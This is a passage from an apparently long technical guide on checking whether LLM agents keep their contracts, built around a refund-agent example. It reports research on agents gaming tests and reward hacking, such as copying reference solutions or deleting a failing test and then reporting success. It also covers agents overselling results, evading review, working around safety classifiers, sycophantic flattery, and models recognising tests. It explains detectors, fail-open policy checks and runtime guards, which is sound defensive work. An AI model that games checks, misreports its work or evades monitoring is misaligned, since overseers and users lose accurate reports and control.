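Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 traces. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them, but κ was only 0.25 because chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. The judges gave the same full label as the researchers on all 31 traces where the two agreed on it, which is encouraging, although those were the easier cases.

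On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose steeply and then fell:

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Passed tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

The comparison counts only tasks that a model passed, so a task drops out if the model stops cheating on it and fails. This explains little of the fall for the Claude models, because Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. But Luo and colleagues didn't standardise the agents' access to the internet or to project histories, so some of the changes may come from the test conditions.

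Many violations involved finding the reference solution in the project's history. NIST, the US standards agency, found a similar problem by reading traces from SWE-bench Verified. The agents had internet access to install software, and some used it to look up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix.

Luo and colleagues also show why blocking one recorded shortcut isn't enough. One patch blocked the original route, but agents could still reach the same information by another. Suppose the shop's builder copies expected results from a file. If the team deletes the file but leaves an old copy in the project's history, replaying the original shortcut will fail, but the answers will still be available.

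They therefore replay the shortcut, run the agent again from the start and audit any new passes by the same standard. They also require an honest solution to pass before they reuse a task. In three case studies, no new attempt reached the protected information after the final repair, and the judges found every new pass legitimate.

### Using more than one detector

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge, hidden tests and a search for edited test files on programming problems. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. In *ImpossibleBench*, where every pass was known to involve cheating, judges caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on bug fixes. A judge that does well on short runs may therefore miss about half the gamed passes in longer ones.

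A second detector can reveal how much the first one misses. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared a model that read traces with a search based on high scores. The model found four gamed runs and the search found three, with two in common. If the methods missed runs independently, a rough estimate of the total is:

total ≈ found by A × found by B ÷ found by both = 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6

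Together the two methods found five gamed passes, which suggests that both missed about one more. The numbers are tiny, and both methods would probably miss a well-disguised shortcut, so the true total could be much higher.

Planted shortcuts give more certain evidence of whether a pass was gamed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to tasks in a way that lets code detect their use. Like a canary, this method identifies agents that take the planted shortcut but not those that find another.

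### Training against an imperfect check

When a team trains a model on a check's verdicts, the check's errors affect what the model learns. These errors are normally hard to measure because nobody knows the true score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which software can calculate that score exactly.

In this task, a policy allows or blocks a tool call on the basis of ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model has to explain the decision by citing the facts that led to it. With only 124,416 possible combinations, software can determine exactly which facts mattered in each case. The true score combines the precision and recall of the facts that the model cites:

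F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One of the imperfect checks tests only whether the cited facts are enough to determine the decision. Suppose three facts matter and the model cites eight, including those three. This answer passes with full marks, but its precision is 3 ÷ 8 and its recall is 1, so the true score is about 0.55.

During training, the model learned to exploit this gap by padding its explanations with irrelevant facts. After 150 steps, its average score on the check was 0.940, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871, so the task was learnable.

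Another check rewarded only the correct decision and ignored the explanation. The model got full marks almost immediately and then learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A model judge did no harm in this experiment.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict such problems without training anything. They ran each check on pairs of explanations where they knew which was better, and counted how often it scored the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. The check that permitted padding was wrong on 20.8% of pairs. The check that tested only the decision was wrong on 50.4%, no better than chance.

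The shop can do this for clause 5. One reply might say that Ana's order arrived 45 days ago and is outside the 30-day limit. A worse reply might list every reason the shop has for refusing refunds. A check that looks only for the time limit would give both the same score, so the shop shouldn't use it for training.

In ten further runs, training on the padding-prone check always reduced the true score, but by widely varying amounts. The models were also small, with about 4 billion parameters, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Thaman's results suggest that the type of training matters for larger models too. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same base model but relied on reinforcement learning (training by reward). Their later training also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the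 cause.

Even a correct check can give misleading scores if a team trains its model on cases that resemble the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested how older Claude models behaved in fictional dilemmas. Training on similar cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, quite a different task, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. If the shop trains a model on conversations like its refund tests, a higher score on those tests is weak evidence of better conduct elsewhere. The shop needs an audit that differs from the training cases in more than wording.

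### A procedure for the reviewer

The reviewer of the refund agent can look for gamed passes in five steps:

1. Add impossible tasks. For the builder, include a visible test that demands a refund on an order that arrived 41 days ago. Confirm that an honest agent and one that does nothing both fail it, tell the builder that the contract overrides the tests, and provide a way to report a contradiction. If the test passes, the builder has broken clause 2, special-cased the test or changed it. For the refund agent, make every call to `verify_identity` return an error. Any refund is then a violation, as is any claim to have verified the customer. Leave these tasks out of the ordinary pass rate.
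2. Protect the test files. Store hidden tests, expected results and their old versions where the builder can't reach them. Make visible tests read-only and restore the originals before scoring.
3. Add a second check that uses different evidence. If the main check compares the ledger, the other should read the trace. Have a person examine every run on which they disagree.
4. Read a random sample of passing traces, as well as any with warning signs. If 59 random passes contain no gaming, the 95% upper bound on its share among passes is about 5%, provided that the reader would have recognised it. Two people should label some of the same traces to find out whether they agree.
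5. Repair the opening and test again. Replay the shortcut, confirm that several different honest solutions still pass, run the agent afresh and read the new passes.

The team should also remove gamed runs from any record that its agents can see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A builder that works from a log of earlier attempts could pick up a shortcut in the same way, even if the log marks it as a failure.

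## Enforcing assertions where the program uses the model's reply

An agent can pass an honest test suite and still break its contract now and then, and a shop with 10,000 refund conversations a month will see even rare failures. A runtime check can stop some of them, because the model only requests a tool call and the program carries it out. *Soteria* makes this a two-step process. The program first holds the requested call with its arguments filled in, then runs it only if the rules allow it. For the refund agent, the check could look like this:

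```
def check_refund(call):
    order = orders[call.order]       # the shop's own record
    if order.owner not in verified:
        return reject("Verify the order's owner first.")
    if days_since(order.delivered) > 30:
        return reject("This order is outside the 30-day limit.")
    if refunded(order) + call.amount > 200:
        return send_to_person(call)
    return run(call)
```

The function compares the request with the shop's records. It takes the delivery date from the order system and ignores any date the model mentions.

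This kind of check works better for prohibitions than for duties. If the agent refuses a refund that is due, it never calls `issue_refund`, so `check_refund` never runs. To enforce clause 5, the program needs another check that runs when the chat is about to close and looks for a message stating the outcome.

### What the program can do about a violation

| Response | When it suits | Example | Main risk |
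|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the call and give the model the reason | The agent can still take the right step | A refund before verification | The agent repeats the same request |
| Ask for a new reply | The fault is in text that nobody has seen yet | A message that omits the outcome | The new reply satisfies the check but not the contract |
| Repair the reply in code | The contract determines the right value | "80 dollars" where the payment service needs "80.00" | A wrong repair hides the fault |
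| Ask a person | The rule requires it, or retries have failed | A $240 refund | Staff approve requests without reading them |
| Stop the run | A tool has already done something wrong | The ledger shows two refunds for one request | The customer gets no answer |

Xiao and colleagues attach a response to each of their temporal-logic contracts. The default is to block the call, but the response can instead be to redirect the call to a safe alternative or pass it to a person.

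The right response to a failed assertion depends on whether the action has already happened. When *Soteria* rejects a call, nothing has changed, so the model receives the reason and tries again. If a tool has run and its result breaks the postcondition, such as a cancelled reservation that isn't marked as cancelled, the system halts.

A network timeout is harder to handle because it may not show whether the action happened. *Soteria* returns the error to the model for another attempt. That is fine for `find_order`, but a timeout on `issue_refund` can occur after the customer has been paid, and a second attempt could pay them again. The shop should give each refund a unique number and have the payment service reject any number it has already processed.

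Automatic repair carries the same risk. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) tested a loop in which a model rewrites a workflow that has broken its contract. The loop repaired seven of eight real failures with a single rewrite, and a checker accepted repairs for all eight. But one of the accepted repairs would have caused a second payment if the workflow had resumed partway through. A separate gate compared that repair with the calls already made and blocked it.

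### Retrying with feedback

*DSPy Assertions* (2023) built retries into DSPy, an open-source library for building programs out of language-model calls. A developer could attach a condition to a call with either `Assert` or `Suggest`. If a reply failed the condition, both sent the model its failed output and an error message and asked again. Once the retries ran out, `Assert` halted the program, while `Suggest` logged the failure and continued.

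The retries worked well for format. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, the share of replies in valid JSON (a standard data format) rose from 37.6% to 98.8%. On a tweet-writing task, replies followed the rules more often, but their overall quality didn't improve and they became less faithful to the source material. An error message describes what the check tests, which may not be everything the developer wants. If the message is "State the amount", the refund agent may add "$80" to its reply without making clear whether Ana will get it.

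Retries also can't make up for a weak check. Suppose 10% of replies are bad, and a check catches 80% of the bad ones and passes 95% of the good ones. About 2.3% of the replies it accepts are bad (0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855)). If each attempt is independent, this share stays the same however many retries the program allows.

DSPy's documentation describes assertions as "deprecated and NOT supported", and DSPy's *Output Refinement* describes two replacements, available since version 2.6. `BestOfN` runs a call up to N times and scores each result with a function that the developer writes. `Refine` does the same but gives the model feedback between attempts. Both stop early when a result's score reaches a set threshold.

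Neither replacement halts the program as `Assert` did. If no attempt reaches the threshold, they return the one with the highest score. In one of the documentation's examples, the function gives 1 to a one-word answer and 0 to anything else. If all three attempts produce long answers, the program gets a long answer and no error. A developer who moves old code from `Assert` to `Refine` therefore has to test the result again:

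```
reply = refine(question=request)
if not states_outcome(reply):
    send_to_person(request)
```

### Comparing checks with the contract they should enforce

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how well real programs check what models return. They studied 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A call site is a place where a program sends a request to a model and uses the reply. Of the separate outputs these calls produce, 48% can determine what the program does next or run as code, and people never see 73% of those.

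Reading the code reveals which checks exist, but a missing check leaves no trace. Anyone who reads the code first may also accept its omissions as normal. Weng and colleagues therefore used four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and restricted what each could see:

1. The specification agent reads the call site and describes its job: what goes in, what should come out and what the program does with it. Every statement must remain true if somebody replaces the prompt format, the parser and the existing checks.
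2. The derivation agent sees only this description. It lists ways in which the call could fail and proposes constraints to prevent them. To keep a constraint, it needs a concrete failure that could happen without it. The constraint must also allow all legitimate replies and not repeat another one.
3. The extraction agent sees only the code and lists the constraints that the program actually enforces.
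4. The comparison agent receives the description and both lists. It marks an expected constraint as satisfied only if the program enforces it at the right stage, strongly enough and on every path through the code.

Three of the researchers reviewed the results, and those who checked the expected constraints couldn't see the code either.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Call sites with code checks both before and after the call | 82% |
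| Call sites that satisfied their whole expected contract | 5.3% (26 of 492) |
| Expected constraints not fully satisfied | 63% |
| The same, for preconditions | 62% |
| The same, for constraints on the prompt | 47% |
| The same, for postconditions | 72% |

The 5.3% is low partly because a single gap disqualifies a call site. If a site needed four constraints and each had a 37% chance of being satisfied, only about 2% of sites would satisfy all four. The median site satisfied a third of its contract, which gives a better idea of typical code.

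Most gaps were incomplete checks. The programs partly enforced 39% of the expected constraints and had nothing corresponding to 15%. Another 5% conflicted with what the program allowed, and 4% were enforced too late or at too weak a level. Programs often checked that a reply had the right format without checking that its content was acceptable. For example, a refund request can have a valid order number and amount but concern somebody else's order. Gaps were almost as common at call sites whose output steers the program (61% of constraints) as at other call sites (66%).

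### Asked for, checked or made impossible

Weng and colleagues also grade how strongly a program enforces each constraint. The shop could apply its identity clause at any of their three levels:

| Level | Identity clause | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for in the prompt | "Verify the customer before any refund." | The model makes a mistake, or a customer talks it out of the rule |
| Checked in code | `check_refund` rejects the call if the owner isn't verified | The check has a bug, or another path avoids it |
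| Made impossible | The agent has no access to payments until the identity service grants it, for that customer's orders only | The access control itself is faulty |

Two-thirds of the constraints that the programs put in the prompt were only requests to the model. Some, such as "reason carefully", are hard to check in code, but 268 concerned format, which code can always check. TradingAgents, for example, tells a model to choose at most eight market indicators and use their exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

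Of the expected constraints that called for making violations impossible, the programs enforced only 25% that way, 40% with a code check and 8% with a prompt instruction. Removing a tool from the list given to the model doesn't prevent its use if the program will still run any tool whose name it recognises. In JARVIS, an assistant that chooses among other AI models, the model made up a name outside the permitted list in all five test runs. The name matched a real entry in the wider catalogue, so the program accepted it. No attacker was involved, and comparing the name with the permitted list would have caught the mistake.

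### Two checks that approve by default

STORM, a program that researches and writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate. The model must answer "Yes." or "No." followed by a numbered reason. The program rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and otherwise approves it.

It would therefore approve a topic after a reply of "no" in lower case, or after "I can't help with that topic". It would also reject one after "Nothing wrong with this topic", because that begins with the same two letters. The correct form looks for permission instead of refusal:

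```
def topic_approved(topic):
    try:
        reply = ask_model(topic).strip()
    except Exception:
        return False
    return reply == "Yes."
```

This version will reject some acceptable topics, for instance when the model writes "Yes" without the full stop. The developer can add that form to the accepted replies or ask the model again. The model may also answer "Yes." to an unsuitable topic, and no check on the format of its answer can catch that error.

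In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, users can turn on a policy check for tool calls. The program sends a model the proposed call and the security policy, and the model returns a decision to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Weng and colleagues found that five of the six return paths in the code for this check allow the call. The program allows it if the reply is empty, if the code can't parse the reply or if the request to the model fails, so it can deny a call only when it has a reply it can parse.

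Two later safeguards would have blocked the call if the policy check had reported an error. They never get the chance, because the check turns every error into an ordinary approval. The correct form allows a call only after an explicit approval:

```
def policy_decision(call, policy):
    if not policy:
        return ASK_USER
    try:
        decision = parse(ask_model(call, policy))
    except Exception:
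        return DENY
    if decision in (ALLOW, DENY, ASK_USER):
        return decision
    return DENY
```

The program must also act on the decision. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, the policy engine denied a click in every test run, but the code that performed the clicks never read the engine's decision.

A team can test all this with a mocked model that returns, in turn, an approval, a denial, an empty reply, a refusal in ordinary prose and an error. The test should assert that the tool itself ran only after the approval, because testing `policy_decision` alone would have missed Skyvern's fault.

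If the program blocks a refund whenever a check can't run, and the model behind the check is unavailable for 1% of 10,000 requests, 100 customers have to wait for a person. That delay is reasonable when the alternative is paying somebody unverified. For a check on tone, the shop might prefer to send the reply anyway and log the error. The shop should decide this separately for each clause, because otherwise a general error handler will apply the same rule to all of them.

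### How many of the gaps could cause harm

The expected contracts are reconstructions that the developers of the 40 agents never agreed to, and another team could reasonably have chosen different constraints. The reviewers agreed well on whether the constraints were appropriate (κ = 0.60, or 0.95 on a measure better suited to cases where nearly every answer is the same). They judged that 48 of the descriptions relied on details of the existing code, but excluding these changed the share of gaps by less than one percentage point.

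Most of the gaps posed no demonstrated threat. Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 through the code and found 290 on outputs where a bad reply could cause harm. For 114 of these, or 7% of all the gaps, the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the route to harm. Other gaps on the same outputs, such as failing to reject an empty reply, were unrelated to the harm.

The 7% covers unauthorised actions, injected content and loss of service. It leaves out gaps that only make a run fail or lower its quality, so the other 93% can still matter to a shop. If the refund agent never told Ana the outcome, for example, that would break clause 5 but wouldn't count as one of these harms. The researchers also excluded faults that appear only after somebody changes the default settings.

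The 114 gaps came from 60 separate weaknesses, because one missing check can account for several gaps. Weng and colleagues triggered failures through 38 of these weaknesses. They used one substitute model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tried up to ten versions of each input, so the result shows that these failures can happen but not how often. They couldn't trigger the other 22, in 15 cases because the model or its provider's safety system refused to produce the harmful reply. That protection could disappear when a developer changes models.

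Small code changes, from one line to 366, stopped the original failure in all 38 cases and removed the weakness completely in 23. Fixing the other 15 completely needed a judgement about meaning, stronger isolation of the code that the agent runs, or other changes beyond a small patch. Labelling untrusted text in the prompt was less reliable. It prevented the failure in one of the two cases where the failure occurred without labels.

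The results also suggest that teams should probably start by checking every requested action against the permitted ones. In 138 gaps, the program ran an action without confirming that it was permitted, and 23 of these were among the 114. Gemini CLI's policy check is a clear mistake, but only one of the 146 gaps involving approval by default was among the 114.

### Contracts that allow for lapses

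Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* sets separate conditions for hard and soft rules. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters p, δ and k if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

- the probability that it keeps every hard rule at every step is at least p; and
- the probability that it recovers from every serious lapse in the soft rules is also at least p. A lapse is serious if the share of soft rules that the agent keeps falls below 1 − δ, and recovery means getting back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

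Suppose the shop has five soft rules and sets δ = 0.2 and k = 2. The agent may break one soft rule at any step. If it breaks two, it has two steps to get back to one. But the definition only counts how many rules are broken, so the agent could break the same one in every message and still satisfy the contract. A soft rule that matters on its own therefore needs a separate limit.

Bhardwaj uses two formulas to show the value of recovery. Let q be the chance that the agent complies at any one step, T the number of steps, and r the chance that it recovers from a violation:

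chance of no violation = qᵀ

chance of no unrecovered violation ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With q = 0.99, T = 100 and r = 0.95, the results are 0.366 and 0.95. The gap overstates the improvement, because 0.366 is the chance of a session with no violations, while 0.95 also counts sessions in which the agent broke rules and recovered. The formula for no violations also assumes steps are independent. If violations cluster in a few difficult conversations, more sessions will be free of them than the formula predicts.

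The benefit also depends on r. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every time after a corrective prompt, but Llama 3.3 70B recovered 50% of the time and Mistral Large 3 only 17%. With r = 0.17, the guaranteed minimum in the example falls to 0.17, which is lower than the chance of having no violations in the first place, so it isn't useful. A corrective prompt can improve the tone of the next message, but it can't reverse an action the agent has already taken, such as issuing a refund.

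The main experiment tested seven models, all now old, in conversations about financial advice. In half the sessions, the prompt contained the contract's rules, and the program asked for one new reply after a soft violation. The other half had neither. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. On average, agents with a contract kept 97.3% of the hard rules, compared with 96.1% for those without. The program logged hard violations but didn't try to correct them, so this small gain probably came from stating the rules in the prompt.

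Agents with a contract kept 82.9% of the soft rules, compared with 98.2% for agents without one. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", arguing that the contract revealed violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But Bhardwaj also says that the same evaluator applied the same rules to both groups, which should have made violations equally visible in each. Either the contract made the agents' behaviour worse or the two evaluations differed. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that contracts improve compliance with soft rules.

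Another experiment removed the recovery step. The overall reliability score fell by about 0.21, but the average number of soft violations stayed exactly the same for each of the four models tested. The score fell because recovery counts towards it. The identical averages are odd because the paper describes the sessions as independent, so chance alone should have produced small differences.

Bhardwaj acknowledges other limits. The software detected every violation in a benchmark of 200 scenarios, but those scenarios already contained the facts it needed, such as whether a message included personal data. A live system has to work these out from the text, which takes longer than the 10 milliseconds per action reported for the rules alone. By default, the software only reports soft violations, and each team has to write its own code to correct them.

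Other safeguards can also interfere with a contract. Words such as "prohibited" in the contract's rules triggered the cloud provider's content filter, which blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions. Bhardwaj fixed this by changing the filter setting and softening the wording.

A runtime check can't measure p, because it covers only one session at a time. The team has to estimate p from many sessions, like any other success rate. Bhardwaj ran 30 sessions per model under each condition, so even a perfect record would show only that p is at least about 0.90, at 95% confidence.

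## Comparing test results with behaviour in use

An agent can pass every check, over enough runs, and still fail with customers. This can happen for four reasons:

- Nobody wrote an assertion for the property that fails. The refund agent might press customers to keep goods they want to return, which no clause mentions.
- Real requests differ from the tests. The shop's invented customers may all have orders that came in one parcel.
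- An effect builds up over time. If the agent keeps notes on customers, a wrong note from March can spoil a decision in June.
- The model recognises the test and behaves differently in it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with a fault that no test in its release process measured. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release:

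| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including those on behaviour |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| An evaluation of sycophancy | The release process had none |

OpenAI's published specification already discouraged sycophancy, but no check tested for it. The company gave the positive numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and finished the release on 25 April. Two days later it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

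The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial relied on similar evidence, so it was a poor way to detect that a model had learned to please people. The shop could make the same mistake with customer ratings, because a customer who gets a refund 45 days after delivery will probably give the agent the highest rating.

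OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a release even when the quantitative results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

Developers now measure sycophancy and report the results. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5 covers both sycophancy and "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more wet-blanket replies. A model that disagreed with everybody would score well on a test of sycophancy alone, much as an agent that refuses every refund scores well on a test made only of late refund requests.

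### Misreported success in real coding sessions

Reading real sessions can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents from the public SWE-chat dataset and from Transluce's own work.

The study measured two behaviours. An agent oversells its success if it suggests that its work is more complete or better checked than the trace supports. It evades monitoring if it weakens a review process without the user's permission, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent approved its code.

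The researchers chose these behaviours after reading individual sessions. Claude Fable drafted detailed scoring rules from a description of each behaviour and some annotated examples, and people then corrected the rules. A model judge applied them to each session, deciding whether the behaviour occurred, whether the case was a close call and whether it was severe. Severe cases were blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production.

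| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Evading monitoring | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The study's headline rate of about 2% for each behaviour describes the public dataset, while the rate for both sources together is about 1.1% for each. The difference between the sources suggests that a team can't assume either rate applies to its own agent. Zhang designed the scoring rules to avoid wrongly rating cases as severe, so the judge may have missed some severe cases.

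Rates from live use also depend on the unit counted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. This and similar misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single replies). If each session had 200 completions, and each completion had a 0.01% chance of misbehaviour, about 2% of sessions would contain some. The two studies also counted different behaviours, so their rates aren't comparable.

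In one of Transluce's examples, an agent had to update a program's integration tests, which check how its parts work together. When one test kept failing, the agent deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user "Integration Tests Converted ✅" and listed 16 converted tests in the same file. The code compiled and passed an automatic style check, and running the remaining tests wouldn't have exposed the deletion.

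An assertion that compares the tests before and after the session would have caught it:

```
before = test_names(original_code)
after  = test_names(final_code)
for test in before - after:
    assert (replacement.get(test) in after
            or test in removals_reported_to_user)
```

`replacement` records the new name of any test that the agent renamed. The deleted test had no replacement and the summary didn't include its removal, so the assertion fails. But the assertion would pass if the agent kept the test's name and emptied its contents. The team can catch that by breaking the feature on purpose and checking that the converted test fails.

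### Passing code and expert judgement

People who know the work can also judge whether passing a test means what the team thinks it does. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents using five models, all now old. The patches addressed 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from three projects, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

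Maintainers can reject good code too. METR measured this by including 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR uses that figure as a baseline:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of patches accepted ÷ 0.68

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. On average, the models' adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviews.

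Not all of those patches were false passes. The maintainers rejected some for poor style, which breaks the contract only if the contract covers style. Others were clearly false passes because they didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's intervals don't include that uncertainty. The maintainers also lacked the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, whereas human developers normally do.

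Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 didn't consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

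| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions |
| Tests check features outside the task | 18.8% | The task describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But about 82 problems were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 have no flaws. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

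METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected patches than OpenAI did. They read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The results probably differ because some of METR's patches came from weaker models that made real mistakes, while OpenAI examined problems that a stronger model kept failing. As an agent improves, faulty tests are likely to account for more of its remaining failures.

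A faulty test can also produce a suspicious pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't mention. The model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes, so the pass partly reflected what was in its training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this audit and estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher put it at 4.1%. A team that relies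 mainly on agents to audit its tests could therefore miss false passes that engineers would notice.

### Replaying real conversations

Hand-written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out. A team can instead take its test inputs from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the company does this:

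1. Take recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Delete the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Search the new replies for known and new kinds of fault, and calculate how often each occurs.
4. After the release, compare these estimates with the rates in real use.

OpenAI tried the method, which replays real conversations, on about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce an estimate of 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. The full paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, also reports results for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. The method's estimates were better than those from difficult test prompts in all four comparisons, and better than assuming no change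 in eight of 11. These results favour replaying real conversations, but they come from few comparisons.

The replays would also have revealed a fault that OpenAI's list didn't include. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a web search.

Agents are harder to replay because they call tools, and the shop can't issue real refunds in a test. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results. OpenAI then used a classifier to distinguish imitation runs from real ones. With these resources, the imitations reached 49.5% on OpenAI's measure of realism, where 50% means the classifier can't distinguish the two. Without the resources, the imitations reached only 11.6%.

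The shop could replay last month's chats with the new agent, using a copy of its order system and a dummy payment service. The copy has to show each order as it was when the customer wrote. Otherwise the new agent might find that the old one had already paid the refund, and correctly refuse to pay again.

OpenAI replays one reply at a time, and in early experiments it gained little from simulating more than one. In a longer replay of the shop's conversations, the customer's recorded messages may not fit the new agent's replies, because they were written in response to the old agent. If the new agent asks Ana for her order number, her next recorded message may be "Thanks, that's great". The method also can't measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and old conversations don't show how customers will react to a new agent.

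### Effects that build up

A test of one reply, or even one conversation, can miss an effect that develops over many conversations. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers on ways that model differs from earlier ones, including "caution that builds up".

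Suppose the shop lets its agent keep notes on customers. Ana verifies her identity in May, and the agent writes "identity confirmed" in her file. In June, an impostor contacts the shop as Ana, and the agent reads the note and pays a refund without checking who is asking. The agent would still pass every test that begins with an empty file, because there would be no note for it to rely on.

A tester can catch this by running several conversations in a row without clearing the notes, switching to a different person in the last one, and asserting that the agent verifies that person before any refund. The tester can also make the same request at the start and end of a long series to see whether the agent has become more lenient or more cautious.

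### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. Each transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

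The researchers summarise the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found a maximum of 0.83 among nine earlier models, using different transcripts.

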